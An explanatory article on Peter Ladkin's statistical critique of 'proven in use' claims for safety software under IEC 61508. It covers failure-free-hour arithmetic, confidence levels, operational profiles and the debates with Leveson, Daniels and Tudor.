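# Peter Ladkin's statistical critique of "proven in use" claims for software

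## What "proven in use" claims, and how many failure-free hours it takes

In safety engineering, "proven in use" is the claim that software is fit for a safety function because of its record in earlier operation. A safety function is an action a system must perform to keep a risk acceptable, such as shutting down a reactor or opening a relief valve when a chemical vessel overheats. Suppliers make the claim for operating systems, sensors and controllers that have run for years without trouble, and usually cite the number of hours of operation as evidence.

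Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist and functional-safety consultant in Bielefeld, Germany, has written since about 2010 on when a count of failure-free hours supports a "proven in use" claim. His main co-author is Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University London. Both defend the statistical evaluation of software, but they criticize suppliers who use the arithmetic and leave out the conditions that make it valid.

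### The standard and its annex

Ladkin's critique concerns "proven in use" claims under IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The standard dates from the late 1990s, with a second edition in 2010. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), it covers more or less everything except avionics and medical equipment. Engineers who follow it estimate a risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. They specify how far a safety function must reduce the risk by giving it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The limit is a probability of failure on demand for functions called on occasionally, and a failure rate per hour for functions that run continuously.

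Software takes on the SIL of the function it serves, but the standard sets no numerical target for the software itself and recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd. They argue that if the function has a numerical target, the software inherits one too, and someone should demonstrate that the software meets its target. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so.

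Software older than the standard is an even harder case, because its developers could not have followed methods that had not yet been laid down. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for industrial processes. Their software has not caused a failure in decades. Read literally, IEC 61508 would require the company to rewrite that software by the approved methods before anyone used the sensors in a new critical application. This would replace a program that has a long, good record with one that has hardly any record. Ladkin thinks the sensible course is to use the sensors as they are. Proven in use would allow this, provided the old and new uses are similar enough.

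Annex D of the standard's Part 7, "A probabilistic approach to determining software safety integrity for pre-developed software" (IEC, 2010), gives guidance on the statistics. The annex is informative, which means it offers advice but sets no requirements. In 2010 Rolf Spiker brought Ladkin a client's question about how to apply it. Ladkin and Littlewood found the advice "sparse and sometimes misleading" and set out to write a replacement. The annex had been in the standard for 18 years when Ladkin (2015) announced *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* to a safety mailing list and circulated their draft. Meanwhile, assessors had been telling him of developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL.

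### How unchanging software can have a failure rate

Software in service can have a failure rate, even though it does not wear out. An ordinary program started from the same state and given the same input does the same thing every time, so if it fails on some input, it will always fail on it. Some engineers conclude that a failure rate for software makes no sense. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli agree that a program taken by itself is either correct or incorrect. But they argue that a program in service receives inputs from an environment that nobody can predict in detail, so its errors occur at random.

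To make the idea exact, Ladkin and Littlewood consider every input the program could ever receive, including freak values from faulty equipment elsewhere in the system. They mark each input 1 if the program handles it correctly and 0 if it does not. These marks never change, but which input comes next varies. The operational profile describes how often each possible input occurs in use, including conditions in the environment that affect the software. The probability of failure on demand is the combined frequency of all the inputs marked 0.

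Suppose a program fails on just two inputs, one arriving once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 10,000. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.0011. In a plant where the first input arrives once in ten demands, the same code has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.1.

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, applies the older urn model to software. Each past run of the program is a ball in an urn, marked with the run's input and coloured white if the run succeeded or black if it failed. Drawing balls at random, with replacement, reproduces the program's behaviour under the input profile of those runs. Each ball's colour is fixed, but the colour of the next ball drawn is unpredictable. The annex's figures apply to any profile, because a long run of white balls is evidence about the share of black balls in the urn, whatever inputs are written on them. Ladkin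 built the model partly to answer a reliability expert who held that the figures apply only if all inputs are equally likely.

Drawing with replacement is the textbook example of a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials, each with the same probability of failure. On-demand functions can fit this model well. In his 2022 article, Ladkin describes a simplified reactor-shutdown device that monitors one signal line. If the line stays high for a set time, the device must issue a shutdown command, after which it clears its memory completely. Each trial starts with the memory cleared, and the trigger then either produces the command or fails to. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that the first failure comes on the kth demand is (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p, and the average wait for it is 1/p demands.

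A continuously running function is, underneath, a very fast series of trials, since the software typically samples its inputs hundreds of times a second. With K inputs per hour and a tiny probability p of failing on each, the chance of getting through t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt). As Butler and Finelli show, that is almost exactly exp(−Kpt). Writing r for Kp, the failure rate per hour, gives

exp(−rt)

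which is the survival formula of a Poisson process, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bernoulli process, in which failures arrive independently at a constant rate.

Both processes are memoryless, meaning that the chance of failing next does not depend on how long or in what way the system has already run. If the mean time to failure is 1,000 hours now, then after an hour's running it is still 1,000 hours, not 999. The arithmetic that follows depends on this property, but plenty of real software lacks it, and much of Ladkin's dispute with suppliers is about that.

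### Three over r

Suppose that a function really does fail at rate r. The chance that it nevertheless runs for t hours without failing is exp(−rt), which shrinks as t grows. An evaluator can ask how large t must be before a clean record would be a surprise. If "surprise" means a 5% chance, then

exp(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so t ≈ 3/r

and if it means a 1% chance, then

exp(−rt) = 0.01, so rt = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so t ≈ 4.6/r.

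A system with a failure rate of r or higher has at most about a 5% chance of running for 3/r hours without failure. After 3/r failure-free hours, an evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r. Claiming this with 99% confidence takes 4.6/r hours. For on-demand functions, the equivalent figures are about 3/p and 4.6/p failure-free demands, where p is the probability of failure per demand. This rule is a close approximation. For p = 0.1 at 95% confidence, it gives 30 demands, while the exact answer is 29.

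All this assumes no failures at all. One failure in the record pushes the requirement at 95% up to about 4.7/r.

In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) applies the rule to each SIL using the loosest failure rate that the level permits. The Annex D table, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the strictest rate in each band. The two sets of figures for continuous functions follow.

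| SIL | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Ladkin, 95% | Ladkin, 99% | Annex D, 95% | Annex D, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 h | 460,000 h | 3 million h | 460,000 h (as printed) |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million h | 4.6 million h | 30 million h | 46 million h |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million h | 46 million h | 300 million h | 460 million h |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million h | 460 million h | 3 billion h | 4.6 billion h |

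The annex's hour figures are ten times Ladkin's in every cell but one. Its SIL 1 figure for 99% confidence is lower than its figure for 95%, which cannot be right, since more confidence always takes more hours. The 99% figure is presumably a misprint for 4.6 million. The on-demand figures also differ by a factor of ten. At SIL 4 and 95% confidence, Ladkin gives 30,000 demands without failure and the annex gives 300,000.

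Ladkin's figures are enough for the claim as stated. A SIL 3 function must fail less than once in ten million hours, and 30 million failure-free hours support that claim at 95% confidence. The annex's 300 million hours support a claim ten times stronger, that the function's failure rate is below the entire SIL 3 band. The choice of figure can decide a case. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client with about 100 million failure-free hours for a SIL 3 function and call this far more than required, but it is a third of what the annex's table requires. Confusingly, Ladkin's paper on the urn model presents the lower figures as the annex's own, so a reader who knew only that paper would think the annex requires a tenth of the hours it does.

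Suppliers like this arithmetic because operating hours from separate units add up. One sensor running continuously needs 34 years to collect 300,000 hours, but 10,000 sensors collect nearly 88 million hours a year. By Ladkin's table, they would meet SIL 3 at 95% confidence in about four months and SIL 4 in about three and a half years, even if no one had examined the source code.

### The meaning of 95%

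A confidence level measures how rarely a system worse than the stated limit would produce a record as good as the one observed. At 95%, a system exactly at the limit would complete the test period without failure one time in 20, and a worse system less often. The confidence level therefore describes how well the test screens out bad systems, but does not by itself give the probability that the particular system tested meets the limit.

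Ladkin and Littlewood treat a confidence level as the probability that the claim is true when they explain 95% confidence as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the claimed property holds. The two figures can be very different. Suppose suppliers submit 100 products, of which ten never fail and 90 fail at a rate just over the limit r. After 3/r hours, the ten good products have clean records, and so, by luck, do four or five of the bad ones. Only about 70% of the products with clean records meet the limit, even though the test passed only about 5% of the bad products, as intended. With 50 good products and 50 bad ones, the figure would have been 95% instead of 70%. To calculate the chance that the claim is true, an assessor therefore needs to know something about the products before the test starts.

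Nearly 500,000 failure-free hours give 99% confidence that the software's average failure rate is below one per 100,000 hours. In his 2011 essay, Ladkin wrote more loosely that they give 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. That doesn't follow, because a system failing at an average rate of exactly one per 100,000 hours has only a 37% chance of running for any particular stretch of 100,000 hours without a failure.

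Some doubt remains even on the generous reading. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that statistical evaluation alone cannot satisfy a safety requirement that says a property *shall* hold, because such evaluation never gives certainty.

### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical functions of civil aircraft, the usual requirement is a failure rate of no more than one in a billion hours, which engineers call ultra-high reliability. Under the rule, with r = 10⁻⁹ per hour, 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate that many hours.

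Ladkin relies on two 1993 papers that turned this kind of calculation into a general argument about what evidence can establish. Butler and Finelli take a frequentist approach, treating the failure rate as fixed but unknown and considering how often a test would mislead. They start from life testing, in which engineers run identical specimens under real operating conditions until a chosen number have failed. The expected duration is the mean time to failure, multiplied by the number of failures awaited and divided by the number of specimens. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one specimen, and 114 years with 10,000.

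A test that stops at the first failure is also poor at catching bad systems. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, a system ten times worse than required still passes more than half the time. Cutting the risk of passing such a bad system to 1% means waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 specimens. Flight-control systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

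Butler and Finelli then reject the obvious alternatives to such long testing. One is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove faults, instead of running the missing hours of tests. They fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment with six programs and estimated how long it would take to reach the required failure rate. For one program, finding the 23rd bug, the last one needed to reach that rate, would take about 340,000 years. Another alternative is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. In theory, three mediocre programs make a very reliable system if they fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures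 are rare enough would again require too many hours of testing.

They leave one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can simulate a very long period of service in a short time. A system with one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing to show that it meets the same requirement. Reactor protection is closer to this case than flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

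Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar end by a Bayesian route. The assessor starts with some belief about the failure rate, spread over its possible values, and revises it in the light of the record. To represent someone who knows next to nothing, they use a flat prior, which weights all failure rates equally. After t₀ hours without a failure, the revised belief about the rate r has the density

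t₀ × exp(−r t₀).

The chance of surviving a further t hours is exp(−rt) for any given r. Averaging this over the revised belief gives

∫ exp(−rt) × t₀ exp(−r t₀) dr = t₀ / (t₀ + t), with r running from zero to infinity.

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. To have a 95% chance of getting through a given period without failure, it must already have run without failure for 19 times as long. The 3 billion hours in the aircraft example give a 75% chance that the next billion hours will pass without a failure.

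The same calculation applies to Ladkin and Littlewood's reading of confidence. Under the flat prior, the probability that the failure rate is below a limit c is 1 − exp(−c t₀), which is 95% when t₀ is 3/c. Their "19-in-20 chance" is therefore correct for an assessor who starts with exactly that prior. Littlewood and Strigini had called the flat prior rather unrealistic.

A better-informed assessor can get by with somewhat fewer hours. Littlewood and Strigini extend the formula to a family of more realistic priors. In the simplest of these, prior belief counts as b extra failure-free hours, so the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). For an assessor who has watched 1,000 failure-free hours to give even odds on a million more, b must be 999,000. The assessor was therefore almost convinced before the test began, and the test supplied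 only 0.1% of the million hours behind that judgement. The prior conviction needs some other basis, such as how the developers worked. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what following the methods for a given SIL proves about the finished system.

In 1993 they had concluded that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better mathematics cannot fix. A system might well fail only once in a billion hours, but nobody would know that until it had been in service for a very long time. They preferred to have plants and vehicles designed so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable.

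Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with a fixed ceiling, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed 10⁻⁷, and the proposed UK version of a newer reactor, the EPR, called for 10⁻⁹. Cheap computing had made it easier to run many tests, because engineers could now run very long campaigns on simulated hardware. But Littlewood and Strigini observed that this raises doubts about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program notices every failure.

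## When past operation counts as evidence

A long failure-free record can mislead even a careful supplier. In *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, Ladkin (2013) describes a fictitious case in which a rugged temperature sensor's record did not indicate what would happen in a new plant. When he announced the paper to the safety mailing list, in the thread *Qualifying SW as “proven in use”* (2013), Ladkin explained that engineers lacked examples of how an assessment under IEC 61508 could go wrong.

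Over the past year the supplier has installed 100 sensors with version 1.4 of its software. Together they have run for just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. A customer now wants the sensor for a SIL 1 function, which may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. The maker of the sensor's 8-bit peripheral chips has discontinued them, so the supplier switches to a 16-bit replacement. The assessor accepts the chip maker's thorough evidence that the new chip executes the old instructions exactly as before. IEC 61508 requires only that the old and new uses be "sufficiently similar", and conditions in the new plant are within the sensor's specification.

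The existing plants normally run at about 100°C. When something goes wrong they can reach 500°C, with caustic substances in the air, but operators then shut the plant down and the sensor's software restarts. The new plant reaches these conditions for a few hours every day. The new chips are more sensitive to them and report errors more often, sometimes four at once. The software logs the errors, but its log buffer has room for only two such bursts. On the third, the buffer overflows and the software crashes. The sensor now fails about once every two weeks (336 hours), a rate roughly 300 times the SIL 1 limit.

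If the old record had been valid evidence for the new plant, it would have strongly supported SIL 1. After t failure-free hours, the confidence that the failure rate is below r per hour is 1 − exp(−rt). Half a million failure-free hours therefore give over 99% confidence that the sensor meets the SIL 1 limit, but only about 39% that it meets the SIL 2 limit of one failure in a million hours. Ladkin's 2013 paper labels 3/r hours as 90% confidence and 4.6/r as 95%, so the supplier seems to "scrape by" at 95%. His 2015 papers give the correct labels, 95% and 99%.

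The supplier repairs the logging code, convinces the assessors that the repair did not affect the rest of the software, and sells 100 of the new sensors to plants like the one where the old version failed. A year later, it has another half a million failure-free hours, this time from relevant plants. Then a client asks for SIL 2. Showing that from operating history takes 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, and the 100 sensors would need almost three more years to collect the rest. The client goes to a competitor that keeps poorer logs but has followed the development methods in the standard, which is all the standard requires.

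Ladkin considers whether the supplier could make up for the shortage of hours by modelling the software as a Markov process, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and estimating those probabilities from the logs. He leaves open whether this would justify a SIL 2 claim. Half a million hours contain the same information about rare failures however the supplier models them, so any extra confidence would have to come from knowledge of how the software is built.

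### What the record has to satisfy

The operational profile of the new use must be identical to the profile in the record. Ladkin and Littlewood stress that a "similar" profile is not enough, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A combination of inputs switches the software into this mode, where it reports its internal data and stops performing its critical function. The developers know the combination, but a client evaluating the software may not. The developers leave maintenance sessions out of the operating record because these seem irrelevant to normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in the client's application, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the old and new profiles differ in only one input.

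The hidden mode is harmful here because it is missing from the record. Ladkin later pointed out that the usual statistical models can handle such modes if their triggers occur at random in normal use, since the resulting failures then count like any others. He has cited Ariane 5, the European rocket that broke up on its first flight in 1996, as a real case of an input outside past experience. One input parameter took values that had not occurred in the software's earlier use, and the software raised an error that nothing handled.

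The record must also include every failure. In the sensor example, the logger itself crashed, so it could not be relied on to record the crash. One failure can also mask another, and the evaluator has to count the masked failure too. The following calculation, which is not in Ladkin's papers, shows how missed failures affect the number of hours required. If each failure has a chance d of appearing in the log, independently of the others, the log stays empty for t hours with probability exp(−drt). An evaluator whose logger misses half the failures therefore needs twice as many hours. If the logger misses every failure of a certain kind, the log provides no evidence about that kind, however long the software runs.

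Each run has to start from a known state, and its outcome must not depend on earlier runs. Even a one-byte counter that keeps its value between runs breaks this condition. If the counter is at 255 when a run begins, the next increment overflows and the run may fail, whatever the input. Bernd Sieker, a colleague of Ladkin's, contributed a subtler example. Linux leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and uses whatever is there to seed its random-number generator. According to a story that Ladkin and Littlewood repeat, someone set this memory to zero to tidy up, and the generator stopped working properly. Linux therefore carries data over from one run to the next when it is working correctly, so a run from start-up to shutdown does not strictly meet the condition.

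Ladkin thinks there are plausible ways to deal with the Linux case, but he doesn't say what they are. One possibility is to treat the seed as another input. If its values vary unpredictably from one start-up to the next, with the same frequencies in the old and new uses, the leftover memory does not make a run more likely to fail after an earlier run has failed. The counter is different because its value builds up over successive runs until one fails.

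Finally, the software must not be affected by anything that people have overlooked. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The program did not need location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Ladkin's 2022 article adds a similar story from a book by Hobbs, about a ship that sailed through GPS jamming in the North Sea. Its radar failed, although the manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS. One small component relied on GPS for timing.

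Comparing profiles is unreliable when an input has been overlooked, because nobody can compare how often something happens in two places without knowing that it matters. Years of operation with a good GPS signal provide no evidence about what happens when the signal disappears. The assessors found the problem by deliberately changing the environment, and could not have found it by counting operating hours.

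### Software that keeps a memory

Most safety software uses stored data to decide what to do, so the requirement that runs be independent would exclude it if taken literally. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that much of it can still qualify. The clearest case is a reactor protection system that, like Ladkin's simplified shutdown device, uses memory during a demand but clears it before the next. The evaluator must prove that the system always resets, or else detect every run that started from some other state and exclude it.

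Testers have used the method in practice on reactor protection systems. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the protection system at Sizewell B underwent 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. With no failures, 4,600 demands would be enough for 99% confidence in that claim. Failures are fairly easy to detect because every simulated incident should make the system shut the reactor down.

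Some functions need a longer memory. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a function that acts when a temperature rises too fast, which requires earlier readings. They split it into two stages. The first stores the readings, calculates the rate of rise, and sends a signal if the rate exceeds a threshold. The second takes the protective action when it receives the signal, and needs no memory of its own, so each signal is a separate trial. Similarly, for software that resets at intervals, they count everything it receives between two resets as a single input.

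With this split, an evaluator who looks only at the second stage can miss failures in the first. If the first stage miscalculates the rise and sends no signal, the protective action never starts, but the failure does not appear in a record of responses to signals. The general version of Ladkin and Littlewood's argument therefore requires proof that the first stage is correct. Alternatively, the evaluator can detect all first-stage failures and exclude those runs, provided that these failures are independent of second-stage failures. But excluding runs is risky, because a first-stage fault might send the second stage an input it cannot handle, and discarding that run would remove a second-stage failure from the record.

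All this requires access to the design. A supplier who only counts operating hours, without examining how the software works, can neither show that it resets nor divide it into stages.

### An operating system with 100 million clean hours

Ladkin and Littlewood apply the conditions to their imagined client, who has about 100 million failure-free hours for a SIL 3 function and wants to run it on a real-time operating system. Annex D recommends its approach particularly for operating systems, and Ladkin has called that recommendation "woefully misleading".

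They argue that one run can only plausibly mean everything from start-up to shutdown, so a single input is the entire sequence of data that the system receives in between, including its timing. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, so the record contains a tiny, scattered selection of the possible sequences. Since the new profile must be identical to the old one, they conclude that exactly this selection would have to occur again, and they cannot see how anyone could show that it will.

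Ladkin had already stated this requirement in 2013. Steve Tockey, another subscriber to the mailing list, had objected that half a page of code could have too many possible inputs to test in the lifetime of the universe. Ladkin replied that a "proven in use" claim requires every future combination of inputs to have occurred in the past. Ten days later, he gave a different condition, that the future environment must have exactly the same statistical properties as the old one.

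These two conditions are not equivalent, and the arithmetic requires only the second. This is a criticism of Ladkin's argument, not a view he has expressed. Suppose each run is an independent draw from some distribution of inputs, and failing inputs make up a share p of it. The chance that n runs all avoid them is (1 − p)ⁿ, whether or not any input repeats. For example, an urn could hold a billion balls, each with a different number. After 3,000 random draws, all white, an observer could be 95% confident that fewer than one ball in 1,000 is black, even if no number had come up twice.

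Requiring future inputs to repeat past ones would make the statistics pointless. If a program always treats the same input the same way and has handled every past input correctly, it can fail only on new inputs. If no new inputs could occur, its record would prove that it will not fail, and nobody would need a confidence level.

Ladkin's urn model may have led him to the stricter condition. Its balls are the program's past runs, so drawing from it can only repeat them, and a clean record produces an urn with no black balls. To infer anything about new runs, an evaluator has to treat the record as a sample from a much larger urn. Ladkin seems to accept this elsewhere. In a discussion of his book *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, Ladkin (2017) replied "Exactly so" when the reliability researcher Peter Bishop described the model as estimating the chance of not hitting a defective region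 of the input space.

Counting runs instead of hours doesn't invalidate the client's case either. If each run lasted 1,000 hours, the logs would contain 100,000 runs. With no failures, the client could be 95% confident that fewer than three runs in 100,000 fail. That is at most about three failures in 100 million hours, well below the SIL 3 limit of ten.

The client still has to show that the old runs are a fair sample of the future ones. That is plausible if the same function, on the same hardware, is going into more plants of the same kind. It is much less plausible for a new application, because the programs running on an operating system largely determine what it has to do. Ladkin and Littlewood's scepticism about the claim may therefore often be justified, but the reason is that the distribution of inputs may change, not that individual sequences never recur.

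In a 2015 paper of his own, Ladkin gives a second argument that an operating system's failures are not memoryless. A few microseconds before a failure that is bound to happen, the chance of failing within those microseconds is 1. In the first few microseconds after start-up, the chance is practically zero, since a system that failed so early would be unusable. If failures were memoryless, the chance would be the same both times. In a footnote, Ladkin concedes that such a simple counterexample can probably be "finessed", and says the question has deeper aspects.

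The counterexample doesn't work, because its moment is chosen using the knowledge that a failure is about to happen. The memoryless property means that the chance of failing in the next interval stays the same if all we know is that the system has survived so far. Radioactive decay is a standard example of a memoryless process, yet an atom observed a microsecond before it decays is also certain to decay within a microsecond. The near-zero chance of failure at start-up is no evidence against memorylessness, because a system that fails at a perfectly constant rate of once in ten million hours has a near-zero chance of failing in any given few microseconds.

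Operating systems can still lose the memoryless property in more ordinary ways. Some programs gradually use up memory, and the sensor's log buffer filled a little more with each burst of errors. If the old units restarted every week and the new ones will run for a year, a fault that takes a month to develop may not appear in the record. The client cannot tell from a log without failures whether the failure rate rises with running time, and so needs evidence from the design or from long uninterrupted runs.

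### How much the profile can change

The demand for an identical profile is also stricter than mathematically necessary, although Ladkin and Littlewood do not relax it. If no input becomes more than k times as frequent in the new use, the probability of failure rises at most k-fold, because the same limit applies to every input that causes a failure. An assessor can allow for the change by dividing the length of the record by k. If k is 1.2, a record of 36 million hours counts as 30 million, which is still enough for SIL 3 at 95% confidence.

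No value of k covers an input that never occurred in the old use, since any multiple of zero is zero. The hidden maintenance mode is such an input, so the example shows the danger of new inputs without showing that every small change in frequency is dangerous. Only the frequency of the new inputs limits the harm. If they make up one demand in 10,000, they can add at most 0.0001 to the probability of failure on demand. An increase of 0.0001 hardly matters for SIL 1, where the limit is 0.1, but it equals the entire limit for SIL 4.

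Most software has too many inputs for anyone to compare their individual frequencies. Bishop and Povyakalo instead compare classes of demand, such as different kinds of reactor incident, and assume that the chance of failure within each class stays the same. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests give 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no more than 0.001. Six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, it is 51 times as frequent as in testing, and their formula raises the limit to 0.051, though an exact calculation gives 0.040. With 300 extra tests of each class, 1,500 in all, the original limit would still hold if any one class's share of demands rose by 10 percentage points.

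This still requires an estimate of how often each class occurs. When another mailing-list subscriber doubted that anyone could know a program's input profile, Bishop (2017) replied that it is possible in highly constrained cases. For nuclear protection, a safety analysis of the plant estimates how often each kind of demand will arise.

In an earlier paper, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) measured how often each block of code runs under the old and new profiles. He used the average change, weighted by block length, to rescale a limit on the failure rate. He tried this on a reactor-shutdown program, running it 10,000 times on each of several patterns of input. Moving to operation with mostly extreme values raised the limit 346-fold when testing had used mostly mid-range values, but only by about a fifth when testing had used evenly spread values.

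The tests on mid-range values never ran six of the 140 blocks that could run. For those blocks the ratio of new to old use is infinite, so Bishop handled them separately and assumed that any fault in one causes a failure whenever the block runs. For the profile changes he plotted, the failure rates calculated from the program's 12 known faults stayed within the rescaled limits. But the method assumes that a block fails in proportion to how often it runs, which Bishop acknowledged is open to challenge. New values can make old code fail without making it run more often.

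Experience in varied conditions is valuable in its own right. In Ladkin's 2013 exchange on the mailing list, Matthew Squair asked whether 100 hours in each of three environments are worth as much as 300 hours in one. Ladkin answered that the only reason to combine them would be a plan to use the software in the same mixture of conditions. Bishop observed in the same thread that use under different profiles comes closer to the even coverage that makes a program less sensitive to change. The k-fold rule supports Bishop's point. In an equal mixture of three environments, every input occurs at least a third as often as in any one of them, so k is at most 3. The 300 mixed hours therefore count as at least 100 hours in whichever of the three environments the software is used in next.

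The rule also gives a rough estimate of how little evidence the sensor's record provided about the new plant. Ladkin does not say how long the old plants spent in extreme conditions, but suppose it was five hours a year, compared with three hours a day in the new one. Extreme readings would then be about 220 times as frequent, and half a million hours of past operation would count as about 2,300. At 95% confidence, that supports a failure rate of no more than one in about 760 hours, but the sensor failed every 336 hours. Even an estimate that correctly allowed for the hotter plant would have been too optimistic, because the bursts of four errors came from the new chips and had never occurred in the old record.

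## Whether software failures can be treated statistically at all

In June 2013, Ladkin's example of a fictitious temperature sensor started an argument on the safety mailing list about whether operating hours are evidence of software reliability. Matthew Squair argued that hours measure exposure to random failures, whereas software fails systematically. If the environment never triggers a fault, he reasoned, the software can run for a thousand years without revealing it, so one failure-free hour is as good evidence as a thousand. That would be right if every hour brought the same inputs. Where inputs vary, a thousand hours sample far more of them than one hour does, and a fault that no input triggers does no harm until the environment changes.

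Ladkin answered that the statistical argument had had "universal acceptance" for decades and that assessors had applied it successfully to emergency systems in some English nuclear plants. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who had run the experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, objected that repeating an argument does not prove it. She said Ariane 5 and dozens of other cases disproved the assumption that hours of successful operation can show software to be safe. Ladkin replied that Ariane 5 did not meet one of the method's main conditions, that the operational profile stay the same. The software had proved reliable in one environment, but he said its inputs in the new one did not overlap with the old ones at all.

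Leveson told Ladkin the same day that this was wrong, because only one point in perhaps thousands differed between the two rockets. Both can be right, depending on what counts as an input. If an input is the full set of parameter values at a given moment, one parameter outside its old range makes the whole set new. Either way, the input that caused the failure lay outside the earlier record, so Ariane 5 does not refute a method that requires the same inputs at the same frequencies.

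Her other point is harder to answer. The code involved handled a rare error and had run only a few times on Ariane 4, perhaps once. Millions of runs of a whole package are therefore little evidence about the parts that rarely run. While that remains so, those parts add little to the failure rate, and the arithmetic still holds. But Ladkin's condition can prevent an accident like Ariane 5 only if someone notices beforehand that the profile has changed, and a large number of successful runs does not help with that.

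Ladkin and Leveson disagreed less than their tone suggested. Ladkin conceded that the method's assumptions mostly make it "impractical for use with real SW and real systems". Leveson thought reliability models had performed poorly for 40 years because their assumptions were false, and she knew of no empirical evaluation of whether they work in practice. Ladkin blamed a shortage of good data and engineers' unfamiliarity with claims that carry a confidence level.

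In 2015 Ladkin defended the urn model by comparing it to arithmetic. Arithmetic is little help in estimating the speed of a crashed car, but it still gives the right answer when someone divides apples and oranges among five children. Similarly, he argued, the urn model gives valid conclusions about any software that fits its description, though this argument doesn't establish how much software does.

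### Five objections and Ladkin's replies

Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, two software-safety specialists in Britain, think little software fits a Bernoulli process. In their 2022 article, they call using a Bernoulli process to model software failures "fundamentally flawed", because the probability of success is rarely the same on every run. Ladkin replied to their examples one by one in the same journal later that year.

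One argument against treating software failures statistically uses a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. On run 65,536 the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong. Someone who had watched 65,535 correct runs would feel very confident, yet the next run is certain to fail. Ladkin answers that the counter makes each run depend on earlier ones, so the runs never formed a Bernoulli process. He says that asking for the program's probability of success without specifying its starting state is like asking for the chance that a healthy man of 60 will die in his next two strides without specifying whether he is in his garden or on the parapet of a 50-storey building.

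Ladkin is right about the mathematics, and a reset before each run would fix this problem. But resetting only the program's own variables may not always be enough. Daniels and Tudor point out that the program's behaviour can also depend on the processor's cache, a small, fast memory whose contents other programs on the same hardware can change. In that case, the whole device has to start each run in a known state.

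Their next program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin doubts that any statistical model would have given high confidence here. The date is an input, and since all future dates differ from all past ones, the old and new profiles have nothing in common. The usual solution is to separate the part of the program that depends on the date, analyse its code directly, and use statistics for the rest. He accepts that this does not always work.

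The statistical methods fail for dates because dates occur in a fixed order, not merely because they are new. Daniels and Tudor are right that an evaluator can easily miss that software depends on the date, and Ladkin agrees that library functions often introduce this dependency unnoticed. He considers unanalysed library code generally unacceptable in critical systems anyway. A proof of correctness would also be flawed if it left out the date.

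The objection about defect clustering is the weakest of the five. Daniels and Tudor cite Hopkins and Hatton's study of a numerical library, in which about 80% of the components had no known defects. If a program has ten components and ten defects, the defects are probably all in two of the components, so finding one defect is a reason to expect more nearby. Ladkin cannot see what this has to do with a Bernoulli process. He is right for a program that nobody changes, because the failure rate depends on how often inputs that cause failures arrive, not on where the faults are in the code.

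Clustering matters when someone repairs a fault and wants to still count the earlier hours as evidence. Daniels and Tudor rightly say that 10,000 hours with ten failures, each followed by a repair, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours with no failures. But they go too far in saying that any failure forces the evaluator to start again. If the software hasn't changed, the evaluator can count the failure and ask for more hours of operation.

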